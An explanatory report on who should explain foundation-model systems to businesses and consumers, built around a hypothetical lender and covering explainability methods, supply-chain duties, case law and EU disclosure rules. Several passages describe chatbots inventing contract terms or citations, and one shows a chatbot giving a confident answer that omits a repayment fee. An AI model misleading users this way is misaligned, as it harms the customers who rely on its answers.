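# Explaining foundation models to businesses and consumers: who must explain, and what they should say

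## What foundation models are and why they are hard to explain

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other people adapt to many tasks and products. The term comes from a Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). One of its examples was GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When a user described a task in ordinary language, GPT-3 could often do a passable job, even if it had not been explicitly trained for that task. Foundation models that take in and produce text are called large language models, and most people meet them as chatbots.

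Businesses build products on these models, and their customers and employees have to decide how far to rely on the results. Explaining a foundation model means giving those people an account of it they can use. This is harder than explaining the narrower statistical models that lenders and insurers have long used to score people.

### From one model to many products

A language model by itself estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Several parties may then adapt it. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023), a research roadmap from Microsoft Research, describes the typical steps. The developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further), often on people's ratings of its answers. A business may fine-tune it again on material from its own field. Users then steer it with prompts (written instructions and questions),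 which change its output but not its parameters.

An AI system is the finished application, which combines the model with instructions, data sources, safeguards and a user interface. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a UC Berkeley playbook for managers, illustrates the difference between a model and a system with Anthropic's Claude. The chatbot Claude.ai and the programming tool Claude Code are separate systems built on the same model, and a company's internal HR chatbot may be a third. The HR chatbot's answer to a question about parental leave depends on the model and on which policy documents the company connected to the chatbot.

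An agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending emails or updating records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a product as an agent if it works with little supervision, pursues a high-level goal through several steps of its own, changes things outside the conversation, and copes with loosely worded instructions. It lists 30 such products, almost all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

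A hypothetical small lender has bought access to a language model and uses it in two systems. The first is a chatbot under the lender's own name that answers customers' questions about fees and repayments. The second reads loan applications, summarises them for staff and recommends a decision. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the lender, which uses it in its business, is the deployer. (The law defines these roles somewhat differently.) A customer typing into the chatbot is a user, and so is a loan officer reading a summary. A loan applicant is an affected person, because the second system's recommendation bears on whether she gets the money, even though she never uses that system and may not know it exists. If she later asks the chatbot about early repayment, she is also a user.

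Like the lender, many financial firms depend on outside suppliers. The UK's financial regulators surveyed firms about this for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to a Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. The percentages are rough because they come from about 100 firms describing themselves.

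### Four things a person may want explained

A request for "an explanation" at the lender could be a request for any of the following.

| What the person wants explained | Who might ask, and what | What an answer has to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | A manager, before buying: can it summarise a long application accurately? | Tests, including tests on the lender's own files |
| How it fails | A loan officer: on which applications does the summary tend to leave out a debt? | Records of errors, sorted by kind of request |
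| Why it gave this output | An applicant: why did you turn me down? | Evidence about her case, including what staff did with the recommendation |
| How it is run, and by whom | A customer: who keeps what I type, and where do I complain? | The policies of the lender and the developer, and the contract between them |

Liao and Wortman Vaughan distinguish a functional understanding of a system (what it can do and its limits) from a mechanistic one (the parts and processes that make it work). People often manage with a functional understanding. In *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, the record of a meeting in Singapore, Chen (2024) gives the example of aspirin. Doctors prescribed it correctly long before they fully understood how it worked, and patients needed to know the dosage and the precautions.

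In Chen's other example, Alice applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's AI system rejects her without giving a reason. She cannot tell what to change before she applies again, and if the system is biased, the bias will keep affecting other applicants. Even a candid list of the system's general weaknesses would not tell Alice why it rejected her.

Neither kind of understanding covers how a system is run. Even a perfect account of a model's inner workings would not reveal how long the lender stores a chat. People care about such questions. Smith and Luka report a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers in which 73% chose accuracy as their primary need from transparency and 49% chose privacy and data protection.

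### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Transparency means making information about a model or system available to those who need it. An explanation lets a particular person understand what a system does or why it produced a result. A lender can therefore be transparent without explaining anything to applicants, for example by publishing eighty pages of technical documentation that none of them can follow. Interpretability is the research field that studies what happens inside a model when it produces an output. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output, so even a plausible explanation can be unfaithful.

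Usage elsewhere is less settled. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model recommended accepting a credit application, and "interpretability" for how it reached that recommendation. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words the other way round. Smith and Luka treat both as dimensions of transparency, while Chen treats transparency and explainability as separate. If a supplier's brochure uses the word "explainable", a lender would do well to ask what the supplier means by it.

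A global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general, and a local explanation accounts for a single output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that global explanations mostly concern developers, regulators and the staff who check models, whereas a customer asking about a credit decision needs a local one. Neither kind can replace the other, because income might matter most across all of a lender's decisions while one missed payment determines a particular case.

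### Why methods for credit scores do not carry over

A conventional credit model takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, existing debt and years in a job, and returns a number. Lenders can explain that number in three well-known ways. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) divides the prediction among the inputs by measuring how much it changes when each input is added to the calculation, averaged over different orders of adding them. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs slightly altered copies of an application through the model and fits a much simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome. For example, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 might learn that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

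These methods have faults even in the settings they were designed for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that explanations may misrepresent the model's decision, that small changes to the input can produce very different explanations, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Still, the methods give a loan officer something specific to work with.

It is possible to apply SHAP to a language model, and an experiment by AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, shows what that takes. They gave three small open models records from the American platform LendingClub, each with the same 21 fields, and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. The number of times they had to run the model for each applicant was roughly

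T × (M + 1) × B = 4 × 22 × 5 = 440,

where M is the number of inputs, T the number of orders in which they join, and B the number of typical borrowers whose values stand in for the inputs left out. For the 250 applicants in their sample this comes to about 110,000 runs. The cost is the smaller difficulty. The method worked at all because AlMarri and colleagues had in effect turned the language model into a credit score, with fixed fields going in and one number coming out.

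The lender's own system, by contrast, reads bank statements and a covering letter and returns two paragraphs and a recommendation. To use SHAP on it, someone would have to decide whether an "input" is a word, a sentence or a whole document, and which number to divide among the inputs. The chatbot is even less like a credit score, because a customer can type anything into it. Liao and Wortman Vaughan give the example of a search engine built on a language model, which one person uses to plan a trip and another uses to write a poem, though the two need quite different levels of accuracy.

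Their roadmap draws on earlier research to give several reasons why language models are harder to explain than smaller, specialised ones. Two of these are open-ended use and varying answers. A language model typically picks each token by a random draw among the likelier candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 70% and "decline" 30% at the point where the recommendation begins. About three in ten runs on the same application would recommend declining it, and an explanation of one run's result would not cover the others. Some settings reduce the randomness, but models can also respond inconsistently to requests of the same type. Asking the chatbot to explain itself adds more variation because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, the explanation depends on how the conversation went.

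Foundation models also have abilities that nobody specified. The builders of a credit model know what it is for, because they chose the task and the training data to suit it. Language models, by contrast, have what Liao and Wortman Vaughan call "capability unpredictability", meaning that even the developer cannot fully anticipate what a model can do until someone observes it on a given input. Developers therefore cannot give buyers a complete list of capabilities, though buyers might reasonably expect one.

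Foundation models are also uneven in skill, and good prose can hide their weaknesses. The models that AlMarri and colleagues tested wrote reasonable-sounding comments on each loan but were mediocre at telling good borrowers from bad. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, they scored between 0.61 and 0.67, while a conventional model trained on the same records scored 0.73. These were small models from 2024 with no training for the task, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A loan officer needs to know that a model can write well about a borrower it has judged poorly, because the officer can't tell this from the summary alone.

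What the lender learns about its model may also stop being true, because developers update their models, often without publishing the details, and the responses change. Smith and Luka warn that documentation written for one version becomes outdated, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a "change" to an AI model under the rules banks follow in managing their models.

The developer cannot see how its model is used. It does not know that the lender feeds in covering letters, or how the lender has instructed the model to treat missed payments. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split in business software for building agents, where the platform provider cannot anticipate every use and the business using the platform cannot inspect the underlying model. Each has information the other would need to give a full explanation.

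Liao and Wortman Vaughan also list the models' size and the secrecy around them as obstacles to explanation. Secrecy rules out methods that need access to a model's internals. It hinders SHAP and LIME less because they need only inputs and outputs, so the lender would still face most of the problems above even if the developer published everything.

The lender could avoid some of these problems by using a conventional credit model to produce the score, explaining that score with SHAP, and using the language model only to put the result into plain words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from tests on credit data, finding that language models are suited to narrating explanations but should not replace the explanation method. This approach isn't available for the chatbot because no older model can produce its answers.

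### What has changed since 2023

Most of the 2023 diagnosis still holds, and developers have become more secretive. Smith and Luka note that developers' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose, fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The main change is the spread of agents. Liao and Wortman Vaughan mentioned systems that could book flights with no human in the loop, but they had mostly chatbots, search engines and writing aids in mind. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of financial firms had deployed agents, although only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set out its expectations for firms and technology suppliers in *Our approach to Agentic AI*.

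When a model acts as an agent, there is a whole series of steps to explain. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. For example, the lender's system might fetch a credit file, misread one balance, use it to calculate what the applicant can afford, and draft a refusal. Every step after the misreading may be correct given what came before. A method that scores each input's influence on the final letter would point to the affordability figure and miss the misread balance.

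Chaduvula and colleagues tested this on two sets of agent tasks, one of them airline customer service. Methods such as SHAP could show which broad traits were associated with success across many runs, but they could not reliably locate what had gone wrong in a particular run. The researchers did better by having a second language model read the log of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and mark which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. These are correlations and depend on a language model's reading of the logs, but they direct an engineer to a particular step.

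Such a log is of little use to an applicant. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study with early builders of systems that combine several agents, one participant said that developers need detailed visibility to isolate bugs, while summaries serve end users better. The lender would need both, and may struggle to get even the detail that developers need. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system, its tests and its known limits. For most of the others, any published safety testing covered the underlying model but not the tools, memory and instructions that the agent adds to it.

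## How the duty to explain is divided among developers, deployers and users

Suppose the lender's chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a fee, and the lender then charges her £300. The developer could have warned the lender that its model tends to make up contract terms it cannot find. The lender could have tested the chatbot against its own fee schedule, or told customers which answers to confirm with staff. The customer could have read her loan agreement. All three had some chance to prevent the loss, so it is not obvious which of them failed in a duty.

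### Arguments for placing the duty on each party

The most natural reason to give someone a duty to explain is that they have the relevant knowledge, and developers and deployers each have some of it. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and hears complaints from thousands of businesses, so nobody else is likely to notice early that a new version reads tables less accurately than the old one. The lender deploying the model knows what its customers ask, how well they read English, and which misunderstandings cost them money.

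The deployer's control over how a model is used is a reason to give it the duty to explain. The lender put the model in front of customers, wrote its instructions and decided whether staff may overrule its recommendations. A developer can forbid certain uses in its terms of service, but it rarely takes part in a business's decisions about what to do with the model.

A third approach divides the duty according to cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For foundation models, who that is depends on the kind of failure. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same model, and testing how well it reads bank statements costs £5,000. If every business ran the test, they would spend £50 million between them, whereas the developer could run it once and publish the result.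 But each lender can check the chatbot against its own fee schedule in an afternoon, while the developer would have to learn 10,000 schedules. The developer can therefore find and explain general failures most cheaply, while the deployer can do so for failures specific to its own business.

People also argue that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs. Both companies profit here, because the developer collects fees and the lender saves on wages. Profit is a better guide to who should pay for an explanation than to who should give it, because a developer that profits may still know nothing about the lender's customers.

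Who should explain also depends on whom the person seeking an explanation can contact. A rejected loan applicant has the lender's address and a reference number, but she may never have heard of the developer, which has no file on her. This is a strong reason for the lender to answer her, even if it must first get part of the answer from someone else.

These grounds conflict whenever the party that the applicant can reach lacks the knowledge she needs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes to allocate responsibility by each actor's knowledge, control, capacity to prevent harm and contribution to the risk, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated firm that uses the AI. These criteria are sensible but unranked, so they cannot settle a case in which the developer has the knowledge and the lender has the control. It helps to separate the duty to answer the applicant,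 which the lender can owe, from the duty to supply the test results and records behind the answer, which the developer can owe to the lender.

### Passing information down the chain

AI Singapore, a national research programme, held a roundtable in February 2024 that reached a similar division. In Chen's account, developers inform deployers, deployers inform users, and both inform regulators.

The information gets shorter and plainer as it passes from developers to deployers to users. Developers owe deployers details of the data and how they processed it, the model's structure, capabilities and updates, its risks, and the rules for using it. Deployers need this detail because they may retrain the model on their own data and have to catch problems before launch. Users should get the basics in everyday language, a notice that they are dealing with AI, and a way to report problems or seek a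 remedy.

Chen also gives the case for leaving explanations to the market. Competition and reputation may lead companies to explain themselves voluntarily, deployers tend to understand what their users need, and some users prefer convenience to a detailed explanation. But deployers can also exploit users' limited attention, and may neglect harms that build up slowly. (Google hosted the roundtable, and its charitable arm funded it.) The market argument seems weakest for loans, because few people choose a lender by how well it explains rejections, and applicants find out that a rejection letter explains nothing only after they have gone through the process.

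Chen defines users as individuals who interact with the deployer's product. This definition leaves out loan applicants, such as Alice in the roundtable's own example, so information given only to users would not reach them. The lender has to treat affected persons as a separate audience.

### How far each party can see

A chain of this kind works only if each party has the information it is supposed to pass on. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that. In the systems it describes, several organisations work together and data flows between them, but each has only a limited view of the others. The paper calls this limit the accountability horizon. The lender may know the software vendor that sold it the chatbot, but not the cloud company that hosts the model or the contractor that labelled its training data. The lender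 would still face this problem if it built the chatbot itself, because in-house systems often depend on complex supply chains too (Brown, 2023, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*).

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, infers from the paper that often no single entity can legitimately be held accountable for an algorithm's conclusion.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company gives the model, usually out of the user's sight. According to *Position is Power* (2025), every organisation in the chain can add one, and deployers and users often will not know what the others have added. For example, the developer might instruct the model to be agreeable, the vendor might tell it to keep answers short, and the lender might tell it to sound confident about the lender's products. When a customer asks whether she can repay early, the chatbot might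 then reply with a short, friendly, confident yes that leaves out the fee for doing so, even though none of the three instructions is unreasonable by itself. *Position is Power* raises the question of whether each organisation should answer only for its own additions or also for the way they combine.

How much this weakens the Singapore chain depends on why knowledge of a risk does not reach the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives several reasons why it may not. Sometimes a supplier knows of the risk but does not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons, and a contract or statute can address that. Sometimes a supplier does not know that it has created a risk, so a duty to pass on information achieves nothing. In other cases, as with the three prompts, the risk arises only when the parts are combined. Someone then has to test the assembled system, and the deployer is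 usually the first party to have it.

The chain therefore still holds despite Cobbe and colleagues' argument, but the deployer's duty changes. The lender cannot just pass on the developer's documents. It must also run its own tests and report some of what it learns to the developer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that there is little research on the actual relationships between companies, so it is hard to tell how many businesses are in this position. The UK survey in which most financial firms relied mainly on their suppliers' safety assurances suggests that there are many.

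### Warning an expert instead of the public

American courts had to divide the duty to warn long before AI, in cases about drugs and industrial materials. Those cases produced two doctrines that are tempting models for AI.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, who then advises the patient. The phrase comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision. The reasoning is that the doctor understands the warning, knows the patient, and judges each case individually. The manufacturer usually has no contact with the patient.

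The lender's summariser fits this reasoning fairly well. A warning that the model tends to miss debts listed in footnotes is useful to a loan officer, who can check the file, but would mean little to the applicant, who never sees the summary. The officer also decides on each application individually, as a doctor does for each patient.

The comparison with doctors does not fit the chatbot, because no member of staff reads its answers before customers do. The lender's only decision was to switch it on, perhaps months ago. Even with the summariser, the intermediary may lack the relevant expertise. Doctors study pharmacology, whereas a loan officer may have had an hour's training on the new software.

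In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), a case about a contraceptive implant, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that advertises directly to patients cannot simply rely on their doctors to warn them. A developer that promotes its chatbot to the public would face the same objection if it relied on deployers to explain the product.

Under the sophisticated user doctrine, a manufacturer need not warn people of a danger they already know about or, given their training, should know about. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued over exposure to a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. California's Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his training could reasonably be expected to know of the danger.

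By this standard, a developer would not have to tell software engineers that language models sometimes invent facts. But people usually lack more specific knowledge. The loan officer already knows that models make mistakes, but she also needs to know that this one misreads joint accounts, which she would not learn from general training. Even people who know a model's specific flaws may be out of date after the next update. If courts apply the doctrine to AI, they should limit it to failures that are common knowledge in the trade.

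A related doctrine fits the relationship between developer and lender better. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the same court held that a supplier need not warn downstream users itself if it actually and reasonably relied on a knowledgeable buyer to warn them. A developer that negotiates a contract with a large bank might be able to show such reliance, but one that sells access to anybody with a credit card probably could not.

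All of these rules come from cases about bodily injury, and courts might not extend them to someone who has only lost money. They are more useful to the lender as a way to check whether there is really a person between the model and the customer, and whether that person knows enough to stop a bad answer.

### Where courts have placed responsibility

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a mistake much like the one about the repayment fee. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy excluded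 claims after travel. A web page linked from the chatbot's answer stated the policy correctly.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Another page on the site had the correct information, but he found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

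Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology, and the lender's customer could use it almost word for word. The decision did not settle whether the airline could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot, or whether a clear warning beside the chat window would have made Moffatt's reliance unreasonable.

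Lawyers have received much less sympathy for relying on chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Such filings are now common. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December. Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Better detection may account for part of the rise. Some courts imposed no penalty and many of the filers had no lawyer, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were punished. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), found that most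 of the American cases involved people representing themselves.

A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and can find out in minutes whether a case exists. Florida's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, as the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check. The library cites a 2025 article that measured error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that look up real documents before answering, though newer versions may do better. The argument for making users responsible for checking is weaker for people without lawyers, who may lack both the training and the databases to check a citation.

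Moffatt received an answer from a company about its own policy, whereas the lawyers presented a tool's answer to someone else as their own work. A loan officer who signs a refusal based on a tool's summary is closer to the lawyers, and should expect to take responsibility for the refusal. She can do that only if the lender gives her the file and enough time to read it.

The American states' suits against OpenAI concern a developer that supplies its product directly to the public, with no other business in between. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The claims include a failure to warn users about self-harm,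 violence, cognitive decline and addiction, according to *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* (State AG Report). The remedies Florida seeks include a court order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they allege the company misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls and reminders to take a break. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

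The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. Because OpenAI both develops the model and runs the product, the suits will probably reveal little about how to divide a duty between two companies. But the idea they rest on, that reassurance can mislead people as much as silence can, applies to any deployer. If the lender advertises its chatbot as an adviser customers can trust, a line of small print about possible errors may not count for much.

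### Warnings under the EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes European law on defective products, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved by one day. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Several other countries are late. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that in late November Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts that had not reached their parliaments.

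Under the directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its instructions and presentation when deciding this.

Good instructions give a manufacturer only limited protection, however. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The manufacturer of a defective product also cannot reduce what it owes the injured person because someone else was also at fault, so a developer whose defective model hurt someone would owe no less because the deployer failed to pass on its warning. These rules leave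 much less room for the reasoning behind the learned intermediary doctrine.

A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the lender would be the manufacturer of its chatbot. The developer could also be liable if the model itself was defective, and the injured person could pursue either company. The developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the lender's design or its instructions to the developer. The two companies may agree on who ultimately pays, but no contract can limit the injured person's claim.

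The directive also shifts some of the work of explaining in court from the claimant to the company. A claimant with a plausible case can get relevant evidence from the company, and the court can require the company to present it in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company can rebut this. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and she can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. These rules make it harder for a company to defend a system it cannot explain.

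The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by themselves. Neither the lender's customer who paid an unexpected fee nor the wrongly rejected applicant could therefore ordinarily rely on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. It is also unsettled whether the directive covers harmful answers from chatbots. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a company might argue that a harmful answer is information and not a fault in the software.

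The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, people who lose money because of a chatbot must rely on contract, consumer protection and negligence law.

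### What this means for the lender

These arguments imply that the lender should do most of the explaining, because customers and applicants can reach it and it controls how the model is used. The developer should supply the information that only it can know. People who can compare an explanation with evidence should check it. Loan officers can do this because they have the files, but customers mostly cannot, and *Moffatt* suggests that a business should not expect them to. The table below shows this division of duties. The AI Act and American state laws add their own disclosure duties.

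| What needs explaining | Who owes it to whom | Who must check |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | The developer owes the lender test results for the model. The lender owes staff and customers a plain account of what each system is for. | The lender, by testing both systems on its own files and fee schedule before launch and after every update |
| How it fails | The developer owes the lender known failure patterns and notice of changes. The lender owes loan officers and customers the failures that affect them, and owes the developer reports of new ones. | The lender, by testing the assembled system; loan officers, by comparing summaries with the original files |
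| Why it gave this output | The lender owes the applicant the reasons for its decision. The developer owes the lender the records and technical help it needs to find them. | The loan officer who signs the decision; a second member of staff if the applicant complains |
| How it is run, and by whom | The developer owes the lender its terms on storing and using data, and the names of its own suppliers. The lender owes customers and applicants a short version and a place to complain. | The lender's compliance staff, by comparing what it tells customers with its contracts and actual practice |

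## What the law requires each party to disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed disclosure rules. The United States has no general federal equivalent, only an old ban on deceptive business practices and a varied set of state laws. Both require businesses to disclose that something is an AI much more often than they require anyone to explain how it fails.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act in July 2026. The Act binds companies outside the EU if they offer AI systems there or if people there use their output. If the lender takes customers in Ireland, it has to comply wherever its head office is.

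Most duties under the Act fall on either providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and offers it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment did not change either definition. One company can be both a provider and a deployer, as the lender is.

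### What developers must tell firms that build on their models

The company that trained the lender's model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly the Act's term for a foundation model. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under the transitional rules reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

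*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the developer to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. The lender is entitled to it because it builds AI systems, unlike a business that only uses a finished product.

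The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Test results and known kinds of error are not on the list. The developer must record its evaluation results, but in a separate file that it gives to regulators on request. The lender can therefore insist on knowing the number of parameters, which is of little use to it. To find out whether the model misreads joint accounts, it has to argue that the general word "limitations" covers such errors.

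Two exceptions limit the duty further. Developers may protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters, need not supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. In the code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) notes that developers may have to adapt what they supply as markets and technology change, so that it stays useful to the firms receiving it.

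### Telling customers that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the practical detail. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready, according to the accompanying communication (European Commission, 2026). The EU's Official Journal published the guidelines on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), so they were adopted between those dates. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

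The duty falls on the provider, not the deployer, so it matters how the lender got its chatbot. In the European Commission's examples, a company that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name is a provider, even if nobody else uses the system. So is a company that modifies another firm's system, for instance with new training data, and runs the result under its own name. The lender bought access to a model and built its own chatbot around it, so it is the provider and must tell users that the chatbot is an AI. If it had bought a finished chatbot and run it unchanged under the vendor's name, the vendor would owe the notice. It is less clear who the provider is when the lender only adds its logo to a vendor's finished product, so the contract should specify who writes the notice.

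One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. It must be visible where the conversation happens, so a clause in the terms and conditions does not satisfy the duty. A general line such as "Services on this website use AI" is not enough either, and neither is a statement that the system uses large language models. Calling the chatbot "your lending assistant" is too vague, because an assistant could be a person. The system must also disclose what it is whenever somebody asks.

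Some conversations will probably need reminders as well. The European Commission lists financial advice and complaints handling among the situations where people are at greater risk of being misled. A customer who asks for the lender's opening hours needs only the first notice, but one who spends twenty minutes working out whether to consolidate her debts should probably see it again.

The rules also apply to AI agents. If the lender's system emails an applicant's employer to confirm her salary, the email should disclose that an AI wrote it on the lender's behalf.

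### When it is obvious that something is an AI

A provider need not give notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", which is how EU consumer law describes the average consumer. Under the European Commission's approach, the provider first identifies who is likely to use the system, including unintended users, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice. If the group includes children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider must assume that less will be obvious.

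The guidelines limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". Most people now know that chatbots exist, but they may not recognise one that writes to them in fluent, friendly prose. The guidelines list helpdesk chatbots among the examples that do not qualify. The lender cannot rely on the exception for its customer chatbot, because any member of the public may use the chatbot.

An internal assistant for properly trained staff can qualify for the exception. The lender may not need the exception for the system that summarises applications, because Article 50(1) does not cover back-office tools that show people an output without letting them interact. If loan officers can ask the system follow-up questions, it interacts with them, and to use the exception the lender would have to show that they are trained and know what they are using.

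The applicant gets no notice under this article either way, because she never interacts with the system.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 50 also contains labelling duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* summarises. Providers must mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform people on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deployers that use systems to infer emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell people they are doing so.

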